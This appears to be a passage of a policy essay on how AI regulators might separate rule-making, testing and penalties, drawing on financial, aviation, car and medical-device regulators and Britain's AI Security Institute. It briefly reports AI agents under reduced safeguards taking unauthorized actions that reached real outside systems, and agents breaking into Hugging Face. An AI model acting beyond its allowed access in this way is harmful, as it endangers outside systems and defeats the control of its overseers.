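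Under the two rulings, a tribunal entirely separate from the rule-writer could still violate the Seventh Amendment if it fined AI developers without a jury, while an agency that combines every function may issue fines as long as nobody has to pay them before a trial. Workplace safety fines can be imposed without a jury because the Supreme Court decided in 1977 that Congress had created new duties unknown to the common law. Fines for filing a safety report late would probably not need a jury either. A duty to take reasonable care that a model does not help criminals looks much more like ordinary negligence, which juries have decided for centuries.

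Congress could avoid the question by copying the FCC's procedure. At least eleven other statutes already have something similar, according to a brief mentioned by the Congressional Research Service. The procedure would also give the Justice Department an effective veto, because its lawyers would weigh the evidence and their own priorities before suing. Congress could instead let the AI regulator bring its own suits, but that would remove this check. The jury right concerns penalties, whereas an order to restrict a model resembles an injunction, which judges have always granted without juries. An agency could therefore probably still issue such an order after its own hearing.

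### What European human rights law requires

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone facing a criminal charge to a public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg treats heavy regulatory fines as criminal charges, even if national law does not. But it lets regulators impose them if the company can then challenge the fine in a court with "full jurisdiction," which means something close to full review. The EU has not joined the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a matching right, so the Strasbourg cases also matter for the European Commission's fines.

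In *Dubus v. France* (2009), the French Banking Commission had supervised an investment firm, opened disciplinary proceedings against it, drawn up the charges and reprimanded it. The Strasbourg court found a violation because the rules did not clearly separate the people who accused from the people who judged, and the firm could reasonably believe they were the same. France's highest administrative court had reviewed the reprimand only on points of law, which was too limited a review to correct the flaw in the first decision. In 2010 France replaced the Banking Commission with an authority that has a separate sanctions committee.

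*Menarini v. Italy* (2011) had the opposite outcome. Italy's competition authority had investigated a maker of diabetes tests for fixing prices and fined it €6 million. The Strasbourg court accepted that the authority was not an independent tribunal, but found no violation, because Italian administrative judges had examined the evidence and could have changed the fine. Regulators across Europe rely on the principle that a combined institution may make the first decision if a proper court can undo all of it.

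*Grande Stevens v. Italy* (2014) tested whether internal separation could satisfy Article 6 without review by a court. Consob, Italy's stock market regulator, had fined two companies and several people over a press release about their plans for shares in the carmaker Fiat. One Consob office investigated, another proposed the penalties and the commissioners decided. The Strasbourg court found this separation inadequate because every office answered to the same chairman. It also objected that the accused could not respond to the report the commissioners relied on, and that Consob had held no public hearing.

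Italy could still have won if its courts had corrected the defects. The appeal court in Turin could decide the whole case afresh but did not hear it in public. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, held a public hearing but could consider only questions of law. Neither court had offered a complete hearing, and the Strasbourg judges would not count the two partial hearings together as a complete one.

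### What "full" review takes in practice

A court may have full legal power to review a regulator's decision and decline to use it. In *Menarini*, the Italian judges had said that they would not replace the authority's complex technical assessments with their own. The majority of the European Court of Human Rights still accepted their review because the Italian judges had in fact gone through the evidence. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque dissented, arguing that a court that leaves the technical core of a case to the regulator has not really decided the case again.

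The dissent matters more for AI than it did for diabetes tests. Deciding whether evaluators pushed a model too hard, or whether 18 successes in 200 attempts show a real danger, requires a complex technical assessment. A court that deferred on those points would review little more than the size of the fine. To review a disputed test fully, judges would need the power to question the evaluators, hear the developer's experts and, if necessary, order someone to repeat the test.

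Repeating a test requires the same model, which the developer might replace long before the hearing. Someone would therefore have to preserve the exact version tested, along with the prompts, the tools and the failed attempts. None of the human rights cases deals with evidence that goes out of date this quickly. A legislature that wants full review to be effective should require the regulator to keep these records, especially if testers are allowed to switch off the developer's own logs.

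In Britain, a person whom the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has decided to punish can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which is part of the court system. According to the FCA's *Annual report 2024/25*, the tribunal rehears the case from the start rather than hearing an appeal, with live witnesses and cross-examination that the first decision-maker did not have. The FCA's lawyers can also change their case, and may ask for a higher penalty than the one under challenge.

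The tribunal's power to increase a penalty could deter people from challenging a decision. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports that the tribunal has said it should "be slow to increase a penalty" for this reason, unless the regulator's committee plainly went wrong and the penalty is far too low. The tribunal fully rehears only disciplinary measures such as fines. If it disagrees with a ban on working in finance, it generally has to send the case back to the FCA with directions instead of making its own decision.

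### How the Financial Conduct Authority decides a contested case

The FCA is the British regulator most like a combined AI regulator. It writes detailed rules for banks, brokers and financial advisers, supervises them, investigates suspected breaches and imposes fines. The statute requires little separation between investigating a case and deciding it. HM Treasury's *Review of enforcement decision-making at the financial services regulators* (2014) explains that at least one of the people who take the decision must not have been directly involved in establishing the evidence. A panel of two investigators and one person from outside the investigation could meet that test.

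The FCA goes further by giving contested cases to its Regulatory Decisions Committee. In 2025 the committee had 14 members, six of whom were current or recently retired finance professionals. Only the chair was on the FCA's staff. Three members normally hear a complicated case.

The investigators send the committee their evidence and a proposed penalty. If the committee agrees that action is justified, it issues a warning notice, which serves as the charge. The accused can then see the evidence, including material that might undermine the case, and reply in writing and in person. The committee then decides whether to issue a decision notice, which may set a different penalty. The investigators cannot appeal if they lose, but the accused can go to the Upper Tribunal.

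Much of the committee's present independence stems from a case that embarrassed the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority. In 2003 the authority decided to fine the insurer Legal & General £1.1 million for mis-selling endowment policies, which are savings plans meant to pay off a mortgage. In 2005 a tribunal found faults in the company's sales procedures but held that the regulator had not proved the widespread mis-selling it alleged, and cut the fine to £575,000. The case also drew attention to how closely enforcement staff worked with the committee that was supposed to judge their evidence.

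The regulator reviewed its process and published changes that July. The committee got its own lawyers, so it no longer depended on the enforcement division for legal advice. The accused could now see what enforcement staff told the committee. These changes are modest, but they directly address the problem Wils described, that investigators come to believe their own case. A lawyer who has not spent two years on an investigation can ask why a witness contradicts a document without admitting to a mistake.

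### Decisions that moved back to executives

In November 2021 the FCA moved much of the committee's work to senior staff. They now decide contested applications for authorization, and they decide whether to start civil or criminal proceedings and whether to restrict what a firm may do, according to Shoosmiths' *The FCA’s new decision-making powers and the demotion of the RDC*. One director, or two other senior staff, can make such a decision, according to the law firm Collyer Bristow. The committee kept contested cases in which the FCA proposes to discipline someone. Many respondents to the consultation objected, but the FCA made the changes as proposed.

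The FCA reasonably wanted to act faster against firms that were harming customers. But a restriction can close a business overnight, while a fine comes years later. An AI regulator would be tempted to divide decisions the same way, letting its executives withdraw a model while an independent panel considers the fine. The developer would then have the weaker procedure for the withdrawal, which might be the larger loss.

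The committee received 383 cases in the year to March 2020, according to the FCA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2019/20*, but only 17 in the year to March 2026. Most of the 383 were routine cases about firms that had failed to pay fees or file returns. Cases for a full panel also fell, from 41 to 9, partly because disputes over applications and restrictions went to executives.

### How often the separate deciders disagree

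The committee rarely decides that the investigators should not have brought a case. HM Treasury found that, in the year to March 2013, all but one of the contested disciplinary cases in which the committee had issued a warning notice ended with a decision notice. Answering a freedom of information request that covered roughly 2014 and 2015, the regulator counted three cases that the committee had considered unsuitable for further action (FCA, *Freedom of Information*, 2016).

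The table adds three later years, using the FCA reports already mentioned and the FCA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2018/19*. The table covers panel cases, which include some disputes over authorization as well as discipline. A case "ended early" if the FCA or an applicant withdrew it, or if the FCA discontinued or settled it.

| Year to March | Panel cases completed | Ended early | Committee decided against action | Tribunal decisions | Tribunal changed the sanction |
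|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 26 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020 | 25 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2025 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 48 cases that did not end early, the committee decided against action in two. This understates its influence, since staff may withdraw a weak case when the committee shows doubts, or may never send it a case they expect to lose. The same selection of cases makes the SEC's win rates hard to interpret. The committee also changes penalties, but its annual reviews refer only to "some" such cases, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

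The changes sometimes go against the accused. When Lloyds Bank challenged only the size of its fine, the committee set it higher than the investigators had proposed, because it rejected a discount they had given for proportionality (Freshfields (2021)). This is better evidence of independence than a lenient decision would be, because it suggests that the committee calculated the fine itself instead of choosing a figure between the two sides' positions.

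The Upper Tribunal, which is separate from the FCA, changed the sanction in four of the ten decisions in the table. This share does not estimate the committee's general error rate, because only people who expect to gain from a rehearing ask for one. In the year to March 2026, the tribunal agreed in all six of its decisions that some action was justified but again changed some penalties (FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*). The law firm BCLP calculated that the tribunal had cut fines by a combined 83 percent in eight cases, but it counted only cases in which the tribunal had reduced them.

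The tribunal disagrees about penalties much more often than about guilt. In 2025 it reduced the fines of two former Metro Bank executives by a quarter but upheld the findings against them (Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds decisions against Metro Bank's former CEO and CFO*). Sometimes it corrects simple errors. In the Upper Tribunal's *Fenech and Dunne v FCA*, a 2026 case about pension advice, the FCA accepted by the end of the hearing that it had miscalculated both penalties, and it cut its figure for Heather Dunne from £399,817 to £277,087. The tribunal upheld the bans on both advisers and sharply reduced their penalties (Solicitors Journal's *Fenech v Financial Conduct Authority*).

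Nobody inside the FCA caught the error before it issued its decision. A committee that uses the same penalty manual as the investigators and starts from their figures can easily repeat their mistakes. A separate panel at an AI regulator would have the same problem if it accepted the testing unit's success rates and decided only the penalty.

An outside tribunal can also be wrong. The FCA's committee decided that Markos Markou, a mortgage broker, had acted recklessly and should not work in the industry. The tribunal disagreed, and lawyers at Kingsley Napley (2023) cited the case to warn that people might come to see the committee as a rubber stamp. The Court of Appeal then largely restored the committee's conclusions but reduced Markou's fine to £10,000. He appealed to the Supreme Court.

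Most cases are settled without testing the barrier. The Treasury's review found that 58 percent of the FCA cases closed in the three years to March 2013 were settled with the approval of two senior managers, without going to the committee. Settling early earned a 30 percent discount and took about 20 months on average. In the final year, cases that went to the committee took 38 months, and those that went on to the tribunal took 50. A firm that wanted an independent decision therefore had to wait longer and give up the discount, so the managers' view of a reasonable penalty is decisive in most cases.

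### The European Central Bank's investigating unit

The European Central Bank (ECB) instead separates the staff who supervise a bank from those who build a penalty case against it. It directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and for some breaches of EU banking law it can fine them up to 10 percent of annual turnover or twice the profit they made from the breach. Supervisors who suspect such a breach refer it to an investigating unit, whose officers must not have helped supervise that bank in the previous two years.

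The unit can demand documents, question people and carry out inspections. If it thinks a fine is justified, it sends the bank its objections, considers the reply and then proposes a decision to the ECB's Supervisory Board. The unit's officers must work independently of the board and may not join its deliberations. A bank therefore does not have to defend itself to the same supervisor it has been arguing with for months.

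However, the people who approve the ECB's supervisory policy also approve the punishment of banks that depart from it. The Supervisory Board, which oversees all of the ECB's banking supervision, can accept the proposal, ask for more investigation, change the fine or close the case. Its draft decision then goes to the Governing Council, made up of the ECB's six executives and the heads of the euro area's national central banks, and takes effect unless the council objects within a short period.

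For a charge based on a technical test, the ECB's system protects the company earlier than the FCA's. Before anyone makes an accusation, an investigator new to the case might notice that evaluators tested the wrong version of a model. This early check matters because a charge alone can push a company to settle. But once the unit has proposed a fine, no independent person reviews the proposal before the board decides. The ECB publishes only the final penalty amounts, so outsiders can't tell from them how often the board changed a proposal.

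The EU courts provide the outside check on the ECB's fines. In 2018 the ECB fined Crédit Agricole, a French banking group, and two of its subsidiaries a total of €4.8 million for counting newly issued shares as capital without permission. Two years later the EU's General Court upheld the finding of a breach but annulled the fines, because the ECB had not properly explained how it calculated them. In the FCA case, too, the outside reviewers accepted the finding of a breach but rejected the penalty.

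### When one board appoints and pays everyone

The Bank of England, which supervises the largest British banks and insurers, has its own version of the FCA's committee. At first the Bank let its own executives decide contested penalties, because it wanted people with practical experience of supervising these firms to do so. In 2018 it created an Enforcement Decision Making Committee of outsiders. The committee's retiring chair, the former judge Sir William Blair, wrote in the Bank's *Enforcement Decision Making Committee Report 2025/26* (2026) that the Bank had "rigorously respected" the committee's independence.

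Blair's statement deserves some weight because he had little to gain from flattering the Bank at the end of his term. But the committee has had few cases, and none of its decisions went to the Upper Tribunal that year. It has not yet repeatedly ruled against the people who appointed it, so it is unclear what would happen if it did.

The Bank chooses the members of its committee, pays them and supplies their legal adviser. The FCA's board also appoints its committee, and FCA staff run the secretariat, although they work apart from the investigators and report to the company secretary. In *Grande Stevens*, the Strasbourg court considered common leadership enough to reject a claim of impartiality. That was a sensible legal presumption, but it does not mean that separating staff is useless.

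Outside panels work best against the bias of individuals, because their members did not choose the suspect, spend months on the evidence or promise a superior that the case was strong. Fixed terms also help, though less if members hope for renewal. The Bank of England appoints members for five years, renewable once, while the FCA's committee members normally serve three years, which the FCA can extend. A longer, non-renewable term would remove the reason to please whoever decides on renewal.

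The barriers do little to counter the institution's own interests. The FCA's committee applies the FCA's rules and penalty policy, so it can find that a firm did not break a rule, but it is poorly placed to say that the FCA has misunderstood that rule. The board can also change which decisions the committee makes without abolishing it or dismissing its members, as it did in 2021 over public objections.

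Cost is a poor reason to do without such a committee. The Bank of England's cost £94,956 in the year to February 2026, excluding the secretariat and the legal adviser, and about half of that went on recruiting new members. Finding suitable people is a slightly bigger problem. Three of the Bank committee's eight members, Philip Marsden, Anne Heal and Edward Sparrow, were also listed as members of the FCA's committee in 2025. But both committees include several lawyers, and a panel that judges a dispute over an AI test mainly needs people who can weigh expert evidence, with perhaps one who knows how evaluations work.

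The European Commission could therefore add such a panel without taking many specialists away from its AI Office. If it created the panel only through its own procedural rules, it could take cases away from the panel when they became inconvenient. The European Parliament and the Council could prevent that by writing the panel's powers into the AI Act, including power over recalls and interim bans. The FCA's committee lost its power over the British equivalents of those measures.

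## Testing products without writing rules or imposing fines

An outside panel can judge a dispute over an AI test, but someone else must first run the test. A legislature could give that job to a body that could require developers to give it access to their models and would report what it found, but would not write rules or impose fines. Governments have divided this work in several ways for aircraft, cars and medical devices. The table shows four of those arrangements, along with Britain's for AI.

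| Product | Who writes the rules | Who examines | Can the examiner force access? | Who punishes or orders a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft after a crash (US) | Aviation regulator | Separate accident board | Yes, through a court | Aviation regulator |
| Cars (US) | Road-safety agency | Laboratories the agency hires | The agency can | The agency, but a court must enforce a disputed order |
| Breast implants (EU) | Legislators and standards bodies | Private certifier | No, but it can withhold the certificate | National authorities |
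| New aircraft designs (US) | Aviation regulator | Largely the manufacturer's own staff | They already have it | Aviation regulator |
| Frontier AI models (UK) | No dedicated regulator | AI Security Institute | No | No dedicated regulator |

### An accident investigator that cannot give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes in the United States, along with serious accidents on railroads, roads and water. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department, writes the aviation rules, certifies aircraft and fines airlines.

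Under the statute on govinfo, the board can hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and evidence. An older text of its rules, reproduced by Chan Robles, requires companies to let the board's investigators inspect and copy records at once, and gives those investigators sole authority to decide how any test is conducted and who conducts it. The board cannot fine anyone, but it can still compel an examination because a federal district court can enforce a subpoena that a company ignores.

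Another provision on govinfo lets the Transportation Secretary take part in an air accident investigation, but the Secretary "may not participate in establishing probable cause." The FAA wrote the rules and approved the aircraft, so an honest investigator sometimes has to blame the FAA. Congress cut the board's last ties to the Transportation Department in 1975 for this reason. A regulator that tests a product it has already approved might be too lenient, which would put passengers at risk. This argument for separation is different from the one about fairness to an accused company.

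The board's powers do not limit those of other agencies. The provision reproduced by OpenJurist requires the board to give the FBI priority if an accident may have been an intentional crime, though the board can continue its own investigation. The FAA can also open its own case against an airline while the board is still looking for the cause.

The board's recommendations are not binding, but the Transportation Secretary must respond to them. Under the federal code, in the edition published by GPO (2011), the Secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must explain any refusal.

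Since 1967 the board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations, and by its own count recipients have adopted about four in five, a high rate for a body that cannot order anything. However, the board decides what counts as adoption, and it has some reason not to propose things that everyone will refuse. Adoption can also take decades. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board called for equipment that automatically stops a train before a collision. The railroad regulator long considered this too expensive. Congress required it in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing it in 2020.

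Federal law prohibits using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Lawyers may use the facts its investigators collect, but not its analysis or its finding of probable cause. Without this ban, a manufacturer's engineers might say as little as possible to investigators, and a jury might simply adopt the board's conclusion. The ban also means that crash victims' families must pay their own experts to prove something the board has already published. But it covers only lawsuits for damages, so the FAA can still act on the findings. A similar ban for AI would give developers one less reason to hide a model's failures from testers.

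The board needs that cooperation because its staff of about 400 cannot know every aircraft well. It usually asks the manufacturer and the airline to contribute engineers, who help establish the facts but take no part in the final analysis. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Two months later the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to senators that Boeing had still not named all the workers on the team that dealt with such panels. Boeing soon produced the names, but it had no record of the work on the panel to hand over, apparently because nobody had made one. A subpoena could not have obtained a record that did not exist, and an AI evaluator would face the same problem if a developer had kept no logs.

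The NTSB also hears appeals from pilots whose licenses the FAA has suspended, which a pure investigator would not do. It inherited this job from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had upheld a pilot's suspension after publicly blaming him for a crash. The NTSB could still face the same conflict, so an AI evaluator modeled on it should probably not hear appeals from the developers whose models it tests.

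Timing is the larger difficulty in copying the NTSB. Its major investigations begin after an accident and usually take a year or more. Airlines can wait that long for a finding because an aircraft design stays in service for decades, but a developer may have replaced an AI model before an investigator finishes the report on it.

### A car regulator that writes the tests and orders recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) comes much closer to the European Commission's combination of functions. It writes the safety standards for cars and the procedures for testing them. Carmakers certify their own cars and do not need the agency's approval to sell them. The agency buys some cars from dealers and pays outside laboratories to test them. If a car fails, or the agency finds some other safety defect, it can order a recall and seek a fine.

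When a laboratory buys its test car from a dealer, the carmaker cannot prepare a special car for the test or complain that the laboratory tested something customers never drive. Similarly, AI testers could open an ordinary customer account. They would see the public version of a model, with its filters, but only after release, and they could not examine a version without safeguards.

The US car safety agency writes the rules, investigates cars and orders recalls, but it cannot force a carmaker to comply. If the company refuses a recall, the government must go to a federal district court and prove that the car is defective or breaks a standard. The same applies to a fine that the company contests. In 1983 the government sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars because it believed their rear wheels could lock during braking. The judge ruled for General Motors in 1987,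 and an appeals court agreed the following year.

Few cases get that far, because carmakers carry out nearly all recalls without a court order. They also tend to settle when the agency seeks a fine. In November 2024 Ford agreed to a $165 million penalty after the agency concluded that the company had been too slow to recall cars with faulty rear-view cameras.

The law also controls how the agency writes its tests. Congress required it to state standards in "objective terms," and in 1972 a federal appeals court enforced that requirement. The agency wanted carmakers to install airbags or other automatic protection, which it planned to test with crash-test dummies. The court accepted the general policy but ruled that the agency had to specify the dummy more precisely before it could enforce the rule. Under the existing instructions, two laboratories could use different dummies and get different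 results for the same car.

In a later case, the agency ordered a recall of about 91,000 Chrysler cars because their seat belt anchors failed a test. The test involved pulling on a block that stood in for a passenger's hips. Chrysler said the cars would have passed if the laboratory had put the block in a different position, and the published standard did not specify the position. In 1998 an appeals court ruled for Chrysler because the company had not received fair notice of what the test required.

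The ruling goes further than the 1995 General Electric decision, which canceled the fine but let the agency's interpretation stand, because it also spared Chrysler the recall. An AI regulator that relies on an unpublished test method might therefore lose both the fine and the order to fix the model. It might need to amend the rule and test again while the model stayed on the market.

NHTSA could meet these demands because a crash test is easy to describe. A rule can specify the dummy's weight, the car's speed and the angle of the wall. An AI regulator could publish the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools available to the model. But it would have to keep the prompts secret, so that developers could not train for them, and still show a court that it had followed its published method.

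### Breast implants and the gaps between three bodies

The European Union divides the same work among several bodies. For many products, legislators set general safety requirements, and European standards bodies write detailed technical standards. A manufacturer that follows the relevant standards is presumed to comply with the law. For riskier products, a private company called a notified body must examine the manufacturer's quality system, the product's design, or both before the product is sold. National authorities appoint notified bodies, inspect products on the market and punish violations. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, which creates a conflict of interest, but the system's worst failure also had other causes.

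Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants to some 300,000 women worldwide. Its documents described an approved medical gel, but for years it filled most of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV's auditors visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. The auditors did not test an implant or check the purchasing records, which would have shown how little medical gel PIP was buying.

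The French medical regulator could inspect the factory without warning and shut it down, but the implants had a valid European certificate. The regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. The US Food and Drug Administration had already inspected the factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell a different, saltwater-filled implant in the United States, and had sent the company a warning letter about serious manufacturing defects. The letter did not concern the silicone gel, but it was a good reason to look harder at the company, and nobody in Europe acted on it.

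TÜV and the regulator each had a reason to think that someone else was checking. TÜV argued that its job was to assess the quality system from documents, and that detecting crime was up to the police and the regulator. The regulator could assume that a certified product had passed an independent examination. Of the two, only the regulator could punish the company, but it knew less about the company than TÜV did, and too little to act.

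The courts took years to decide what the certifier should have done. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies such as TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left it to national law to decide whether a careless certifier must compensate patients.

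National courts then gave different answers. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in a related case three years later it accepted that patients could in principle sue a certifier. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that TÜV had been negligent. PIP had collapsed more than a decade earlier, and its founder, whom a French court had convicted of fraud, had died.

Under the Court of Justice's rule, a certifier must investigate when it sees evidence of a problem, but it will see little evidence if it only reads what the manufacturer gives it. A 2017 EU regulation addressed this by requiring certifiers of medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. The equivalent for AI would be a tester that runs the model instead of reviewing the developer's test results. A statute that divides the functions also needs to specify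 who must pass a warning to whom. For example, a surgeon's complaint in France should have reached the auditors in Germany long before 2010.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA has every power that the notified body lacked. It writes the rules for aircraft, decides whether a new design is safe, and can ground a fleet or fine a manufacturer. But it has never had enough engineers to check a modern airliner by itself. For decades it has authorized some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all this work inside the agency would take about 10,000 more employees and cost $1.8 billion.

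The arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings set off the software on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The pilots lost control, and 346 people died.

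Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and the FAA specialists who should have reassessed it did not fully understand the change. The FAA had also handed over more of the work as the project went on. Boeing's authorized staff at first handled 28 of 87 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would prove that each part met the rules. By November 2016 they handled 79 of 91. The FAA office that supervised about 1,500 of these employees had only about 45 people.

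In 2019, American specialists and experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, including the European Union's, reviewed the certification and concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The next year, investigators for a committee of the House of Representatives found several occasions on which Boeing's authorized employees had known of a safety concern and failed to tell the FAA. They also obtained a 2016 survey in which 39 percent of the employees who responded had noticed possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

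A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary disagreed that delegation was the problem, reporting in January 2020 that the system was sound and that ending it would not make flying safer. The safety record gives this view some support, since flying became extremely safe during decades when the FAA used delegation. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft better than any official could. But these advantages depend on the engineers being willing to report bad news and on someone at the FAA being able to understand it.

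In December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to manufacturers' employees but changed the terms. The FAA must now approve each of these employees and assign them advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfere with the employees' work face fines. Manufacturers must disclose information about safety-critical systems. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react before it delegates a finding on the most critical design features. In September 2019, the NTSB, which had no part in approving the aircraft, had criticized Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize an MCAS failure and respond within seconds.

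The FAA's experience is a warning for the European Commission, whose AI safety unit had 36 people when enforcement began. A regulator that can demand a model's source code may still rely on the developer's engineers to explain it. The developer then controls most of what the regulator knows about the model, even though the statute gives the regulator the final decision.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

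Britain has the reverse problem with AI, because its AI Security Institute (AISI) has the expertise but no powers. The government founded it in November 2023, when leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and has found dozens of weaknesses in frontier models in pre-release tests. In late 2024, AISI tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

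AISI does not write rules for developers or fine them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes Britain as relying on regulators that already oversee particular sectors. A bank that misuses an AI model may have to answer to the financial regulator, but the company that built the model has no regulator of its own. If AISI finds that a model can help someone attack a power station, it can tell the developer and the government, but it depends on one of them to act.

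AISI can get more access to models than ordinary customers. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity tests on agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had internet access, tools and reduced safeguards. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions over 122 test runs, some of which reached real outside systems. AISI found no resulting harm. The incident supports the case for testing before release, but it also shows that a tester can endanger outsiders. A body with the legal power to demand dangerous versions of a model would need a legal duty to contain them, and someone else would need to check that it did so.

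In September, Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI's voluntary pre-release testing, the first time it had left the institute out, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would now review the most advanced models, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

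*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior American official who gave the reason that "they're American companies." Britain had no legal recourse, because AISI could not go to court, as the NTSB can, and no British law made the companies wait before selling the models. AISI could still test a public model as any customer could, but that would be too late to affect the release, and AISI would learn less about what the model could do without its filters.

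Ministers had to negotiate for access, which returned after 17 days. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's written statement to Parliament, describes talks with developers at a royal gathering in Scotland and with American officials at the United Nations. By October 12, AISI was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan would not promise that the arrangement would last. In an interview reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), he said a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

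A tester in this position has reason to be tactful, because a developer embarrassed by a result AISI publishes may give it less access to its next model. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, and its report on the July incidents was unflattering to both Anthropic and OpenAI. The NTSB, by contrast, can criticize Boeing publicly and still compel it to provide information by subpoena.

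### Plans to give Britain legal powers

The British government has been slow to give AISI statutory powers. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether it would do so. The minister replied in a written answer, *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them. The government's plans for new laws, which the King set out in May 2026, included nothing further on regulating AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

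Over the summer, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, proposed a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. It argued that AISI's tests were not linked to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked what companies had to report after such an incident.

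On October 19 the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would come later.

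Smith (2026) reads the amendment much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion article. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under the bill, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run tests of its own, and penalize it for refusing. If this reading is right, Britain would be moving toward combining these functions as the European Commission does, with ministers writing the detailed rules and controlling the tests and penalties. The power's reach will depend largely on regulations that ministers have yet to write.

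Smith objects that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose early access to them if it makes demands. The article mentions research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. These figures suggest that regulation delays or prevents some releases, although they do not show that testing requirements are the cause. Britain's voluntary approach did not protect its early access in September.

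A legal power for AISI to test models would have strengthened Britain's position in the September dispute, but would not have settled it by itself. The companies would have faced a British legal demand and a contrary request from the White House. Because a request is weaker than a law, a developer would have had a good reason to refuse the White House, or would have had to break British law openly. Britain would also need some way to act against a company whose staff and computers are mostly in California. Its most realistic threat would be to keep the model off the British market, which would hurt British customers too.

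*Guardrails for growth* (November 18, 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law. They include the lack of a power to obtain models, but also the lack of agreed limits on acceptable risk and of a power to restrict or halt a release. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. It wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

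### What a tester without sanctions needs from others

A law can give an agency the power to compel tests without the power to write rules or impose fines, as the NTSB shows, but a court must be able to enforce it. The agency does not need to fine developers for refusing access itself if a judge can order access within days. Speed matters because a developer that expects to release a model next week gains a lot from a month's delay. The order must also cover records. Boeing's missing paperwork and PIP's false documents defeated examiners in different ways, and a legal duty to keep logs of a model's development and tests would help with both problems.

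The tester also depends on whoever writes the rules, since it cannot judge whether 18 successful attacks in 200 attempts are too many until someone has set a limit. The 1972 court ruling on crash-test dummies suggests a sensible division of labor in which the rule-writer describes the danger and sets the limit, and the tester chooses a method precise enough for another laboratory to repeat.

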